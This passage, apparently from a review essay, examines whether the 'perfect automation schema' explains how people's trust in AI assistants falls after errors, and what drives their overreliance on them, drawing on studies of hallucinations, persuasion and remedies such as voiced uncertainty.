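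Choices are a poor measure of forgiveness, however. Take a user who would put her trust in her own judgment at 70 out of 100, her trust in an expert at 83 and her trust in an AI at 74. Each adviser makes one mistake and loses six points. The expert is now at 77 and the AI at 68, so she keeps listening to the expert and stops using the AI. Anyone who recorded only her choices would conclude that she forgave the expert and not the AI, although both lost the same amount of trust. Some of what looks like unforgiving behaviour could come from a lower starting point. (This can't rescue the 2002 result, where the machine started out ahead of the human aid.)

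People may also give up on a machine because they expect it to repeat its mistakes, whereas a person might learn from them. Candrian and Scherer (2023), in *How Terminology Affects Users’ Responses to System Failures*, argue that people expect this of rule-based programs because they see them as unable to learn. In three studies, users reacted more favourably after a failure if the researchers had called the system "AI", which suggests something that learns, rather than "algorithmic".

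This explanation can hold even if nobody believes machines are perfect. People only have to expect a program to keep doing what it did last time, as many programs do. But Rieger and colleagues found almost no difference between an AI described as learning and a decision support system described as fixed, so the wording probably matters only in some settings.

Direct comparisons also give mixed results. Kares (2023), in *Trust in hybrid human‐automated decision‐support*, studied a different kind of failure, a mostly male preselection of job candidates that hinted at bias. Participants trusted fully automated decisions less in general, but they didn't see the violation differently when a machine had made the selection. In *Human-Robot Interaction and Perceived Irrationality* (2024), by contrast, participants were significantly less forgiving of robots than of humans or search engines. Yet most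 of them trusted the robot as much as before, or more, after watching it make mistakes. People may hold errors against robots less than they say they do.

Many papers nonetheless present the matter as settled. *Trust Formation, Error Impact, and Repair in Human–AI Financial Advisory*, from October 2025, gives the perfect automation schema as a cause of algorithm aversion, and *A Double-Edged Algorithm Attitude*, from June 2026, contains the general claim that people tolerate failure less in algorithms than in humans. *The guarded engagement loop*, also from June 2026, is closer to the evidence. It acknowledges the early finding that equal errors can reduce confidence in an algorithm more than in a person, but adds that later work has found reactions to be more variable, depending on factors such as the task, the user's experience and whether the user can check the answer.

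## Does the schema explain overreliance on AI assistants?

Each aid in the earlier experiments did one narrow job, such as finding a soldier in a photograph or recommending a loan, whereas assistants like ChatGPT answer questions on almost anything. These assistants run on large language models, programs that learn to write by processing huge amounts of text, and sometimes produce fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. *GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) raises the question of whether the classic effects of automation, found among trained operators in narrow domains, also occur when untrained people use a general tool.

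If the perfect automation schema applies to AI assistants, a new user would expect the assistant to be right almost every time and so would seldom check its answers. After noticing an error, the user would trust it much less and stop using it.

Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers’ trust in intelligent automated systems*, apply the schema to ChatGPT. As an example of people assuming that machines are perfect, they cite the many users who trusted its output, including references it had made up. They did not test whether this assumption explains the trust. They also suggest that users trusted ChatGPT because they stood to gain a lot from it, an explanation that doesn't require users to think it flawless.

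Qadir and Mumtaz (2026), in *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*, describe a similar pattern with AI tutors, in which learners accept answers uncritically or reject the tutor too readily after errors. They draw on earlier research and about 105,000 YouTube comments, which can't show how a learner's trust changed when the tutor made a mistake.

### Do people expect near-perfect answers?

People overestimate AI assistants. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o, all much weaker than today's best models. Each participant read 40 questions with the model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The models answered only 50% to 63% of the questions correctly, but participants generally thought the models were right more often.

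Participants were also bad at telling which answers were wrong. If one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, participants would have rated the right one higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer about 75% to 78% of the time.

However, people can overestimate an assistant's accuracy without expecting perfection. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. Suppose a user knows from experience that her assistant is right 80% of the time. She would overestimate its accuracy on a set where it is right 55% of the time, because she couldn't tell that these questions were unusually hard for it.

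The overestimation also did little harm in this experiment. Participants gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, and 82% of these matched the model's. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Most participants would probably have done worse without the model, so their reliance on it wasn't misuse.

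Surveys give little sign that users think assistants are perfect. *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (Bouyzourn and Birch, 2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, who rated their trust in ChatGPT from 1 to 5. Frequent users averaged 3.43 and infrequent users 2.85. Students who said they understood how language models work trusted it less than the others (3.06 against 3.35). *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, and found that only six expressed unrestricted trust.

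Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking it. If few people think assistants are perfect but most employees still don't check the output, something other than the schema must explain much of that failure.

These surveys can't rule out that people expected perfection when they first encountered ChatGPT. By the time of the German-language survey, 82% of respondents already knew about hallucinations. One respondent recalled once being almost naive about how many questions it would answer correctly.

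### When users learn about the errors

The best test of what happens next is *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026). Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant always argued for the right answer in some groups and always for the wrong answer in others. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation.

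In the fifth conversation, the assistant always disagreed with the participant. The table gives the percentage of participants who adopted its answer. Jones and colleagues' first two experiments used questions that participants were unsure about, and the third used questions that participants had answered correctly and confidently.

| Participant's view of the last question | Learned the correct answers? | Assistant had been right four times | Assistant had been wrong four times |
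|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Confident and correct | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Confident and correct | No | 38% | 48% |

People who learned the correct answers relied less on a bad assistant, but many still followed it. After watching it fail all four times, 61% of those who were unsure still switched to its answer. The researchers estimated that about 40% of people this unsure would have switched by chance, so the assistant still had some influence, but less than the 61% suggests.

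Among people who were confident in their own answer, only 21% followed the assistant that had always been wrong. Dzindolet and colleagues described in 2001 how people compare an aid's reliability with their own, and this comparison explains the result better than the schema does. A user who has no idea of the answer may follow an assistant she distrusts, because she trusts herself even less.

One result looks more like the schema. In a fourth experiment, the adviser was either the language model GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone learned the correct answers. In the groups whose adviser would be right half the time, GPT-5 persuaded 74% of the people who disagreed with it on the first question, before the adviser had any record, and the human adviser persuaded 50%. After two right answers and two wrong ones, GPT-5 persuaded 55% and the human 45%, drops of 19 and 5 percentage points.

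But a good record also helped GPT-5 more than it helped human advisers. After being right four times, GPT-5 persuaded 90% of people, while human advisers with the same record persuaded only 51%. People seem to have responded more strongly to the machine's record, whether good or bad, as those with high expectations did in Pop's luggage-screening study.

It is also doubtful that beliefs about machines caused the difference. Jones and colleagues didn't tell participants whether their adviser was human, and 53% of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI. These people were about as easy to persuade as those who guessed correctly. If the schema had caused the difference, it should have affected anyone who thought they were talking to a machine. The participants gave their guesses only at the end, though, so the conversations may have influenced those guesses.

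Average reliance might also fall only moderately if a minority of users, who are strict all-or-none thinkers, stop listening to the assistant completely while everyone else adjusts a little. Researchers would have to measure the schema in each person to find out, and neither Jones and colleagues nor Steyvers and colleagues did.

Other work suggests that people don't treat all errors alike. *UB study finds framing can boost employee confidence in AI* (Manne, 2025) describes an experiment in which University at Buffalo researchers gave more than 300 working adults scenarios about relying on an AI at work. Participants tended to forgive a small mistake, especially if the researchers had described the AI as highly competent. Their trust fell sharply after a major mistake, regardless of the description.

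The sharp fall after a major mistake fits the schema, but it may also be sensible, because a major mistake does more harm. The tolerance of small mistakes fits less well, because an all-or-none thinker should take even a small error as a sign that the system is broken. Dzindolet and colleagues also reasoned that errors stand out more when people expect few of them. If so, describing the AI as competent should have made people less forgiving. However, the participants only read about the errors, and they might react differently to an assistant that had misled them.

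When Ryser and colleagues asked users how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% reported no change, 20% a minor loss and 31% a significant loss. The survey probably understates how many people stopped using ChatGPT, since those who gave up on it are less likely to answer questions about using it.

Many users stop trusting an assistant for one kind of task but still trust it for others. One student whom Bouyzourn and Birch interviewed stopped trusting ChatGPT for complex work after finding that some of its references didn't exist, but still trusted it with grammar. In a 2026 study, *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, one participant didn't expect a full answer from the model and gave it only "manageable tasks".

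This is a reasonable way to treat a tool that does some things very well and others badly. Saßmannshausen and Wagener (2026) argue in *Rethink Your Mental Model in the Age of Generative AI* that the mental models people carried over from more predictable machines describe such tools poorly. All-or-none thinking would be one of those models, and at least some users seem to have dropped it.

### When nobody points out the errors

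The schema predicts that users will abandon a machine only if they notice it make an error. Dzindolet's students could see the contrast detector miss a soldier standing in plain view. A language model's wrong answer usually reads like a right one, and people often ask about things they don't know.

Jones and colleagues found that people noticed an AI assistant's false answers mainly when they already knew the right ones. They estimated that when someone was 50% confident in her answer, the assistant was only about one percentage point more persuasive when arguing for the truth than when arguing for a falsehood. At 90% confidence, the gap was about 17 points.

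Unnoticed errors can produce the high expectations that, according to the schema, users start with. If an assistant is wrong 10% of the time and a user notices one error in five, she sees two errors in every hundred answers. She may well conclude that the assistant is 98% accurate, even if she began with no particular belief about machines. This might partly explain why frequent users trust ChatGPT more, but people who trust it more probably also choose to use it more.

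People often make the opposite mistake with simpler aids. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* describes a simulated warehouse in which the automation was right 75% of the time, and people who had heard it was 60% or 75% reliable underestimated it. One plausible reason for the difference is that errors are easier to see in such tasks.

One respondent to a survey by Ryser and colleagues had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts. After seeing the survey's example of a hallucination, this person wondered whether to stop using ChatGPT altogether. That reaction is close to the collapse in trust that the schema predicts, and it came from learning about a kind of error that the respondent might have been missing for months.

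Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, studied what people do when they get bad advice and no correction. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle. They chose questions that their language model almost always got wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

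In the first experiment, people without the assistant declined to answer 36% of the time, and people who could consult it 6%. Across the experiments, when no money was at stake, those without it were right 27.5% of the time and those with it 9.2%. Their average confidence, which one experiment measured on a scale from 0 to 100, was 29.6 without the assistant and 75.9 with it. People who declined to answer may have lowered the 29.6 average, but even if they all rated their confidence at zero, the others averaged only about 36.

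Marcoccia and colleagues didn't measure the schema either. A confidence of 76 is also well below certainty, so participants could have followed the assistant without thinking it perfect.

### Other reasons to rely on an assistant

People may rely on an assistant because it is good enough to rely on. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their participants weren't sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the assistant was almost always wrong. But the participants didn't know that, and several better models often got most of the same questions right. Someone used to those models had some reason to expect good advice, and their mistake would be assuming that this assistant was like the others.

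Checking also takes effort. Suppose an assistant is right 95% of the time, an error wastes half an hour, and checking an answer takes five minutes. Skipping the check loses a minute and a half on average, so the user is right to skip it. If an error would waste ten hours, skipping the check loses thirty minutes on average, so the user should check. Some people seem to reason this way. One of Ryser and colleagues' respondents reported trusting ChatGPT completely when a mistake was acceptable, but only 70% to 80% when the answer had to be right.

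The effect of money supports saved effort over the schema as an explanation. In some groups, Marcoccia and colleagues paid participants ten cents for each right answer and took away ten cents for each wrong one. People who think an assistant is nearly perfect should consult it at least as often when money is at stake. Instead, these participants consulted it less often than unpaid ones, on 4.93 questions out of six rather than 5.44 in one experiment, and 4.53 rather than 5.27 in another. They seem to have had doubts about the assistant but acted on them only when money was at stake. They still consulted it on most questions, though, so saved effort is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

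Saving effort explains even less of what Jones and colleagues found, since their participants had already answered every question and could easily have kept their answers. In the 2002 experiments, students who had already answered mostly stuck with their own decisions. But the contrast detector in those experiments could only display "present" or "absent", while a language model can also produce arguments for its answer.

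The arguing seems to matter a lot. In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues had the assistant either hold a conversation or display one sentence giving the supposedly correct answer. The conversation won over 42% of participants and the bare sentence 17%. If people followed the assistant mainly because they believed machines are reliable, the bare sentence should have worked nearly as well. (The researchers introduced it as a hint from an "experimental" AI assistant, which may have weakened it.)

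Steyvers and colleagues also found that longer explanations made people more confident in an answer without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) similarly concludes that users' confidence depends mainly on how an answer sounds. A fluent answer could persuade someone who has no special beliefs about machines, just as a fluent person could.

Automation bias is harder to separate from the schema. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, call something similar "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They studied it in three experiments with 1,372 people, using puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. As Marcoccia and colleagues describe the results, people who consulted an AI that was wrong became less accurate but more confident. This leaves open why people surrender. It might be because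 they think the machine is flawless, because they are tired, or because the answer sounds right.

### Which remedies have researchers tried?

Having the assistant express doubt in words helps people judge its answers. In a further experiment, Steyvers and colleagues had models begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure", and people rated these answers lower. The researchers then kept only the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, to simulate an assistant that expresses doubt when it should. People's estimates of the assistant's accuracy were then closer to the truth, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their own answers to the questions didn't improve, because knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one. Expressing doubt might help more where people can look the answer up or ask an expert.

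Explanations have had less effect. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), two kinds of explanation changed neither people's confidence in their decisions nor how much they said they relied on the AI. People were slightly more confident when the AI's certainty was high. Explanations can also backfire. Dzindolet's students relied more on a poor detector after learning why it erred.

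*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found that an assistant's refusals to answer some questions didn't make its definite answers seem more certain. That is mildly reassuring, since some of those answers were hallucinations, but it also means that an assistant may gain little trust by refusing when it should.

Involving users in an AI assistant's work can improve the results without making their trust more accurate. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use an assistant that planned and carried out everyday tasks such as booking flights. Users who helped with the planning and execution could repair flawed plans and correct mistakes as the assistant worked. But their trust didn't match the outcomes any better, probably because wrong plans looked plausible. Helping was also mentally demanding, and in some tasks users made the plan worse.

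Paying film-quiz participants for accuracy helped modestly. Those who had the assistant were right 14% to 17% of the time instead of 7% to 11%, still well below those who had no assistant.

Telling people the correct answers had the clearest effect on reliance, but outside a laboratory there is often nobody to do it. A user could get some of the same benefit by checking a few answers picked at random, including ones that look fine. If an assistant is wrong 10% of the time, a user who carefully checks ten answers has about a 65% chance of finding at least one error.
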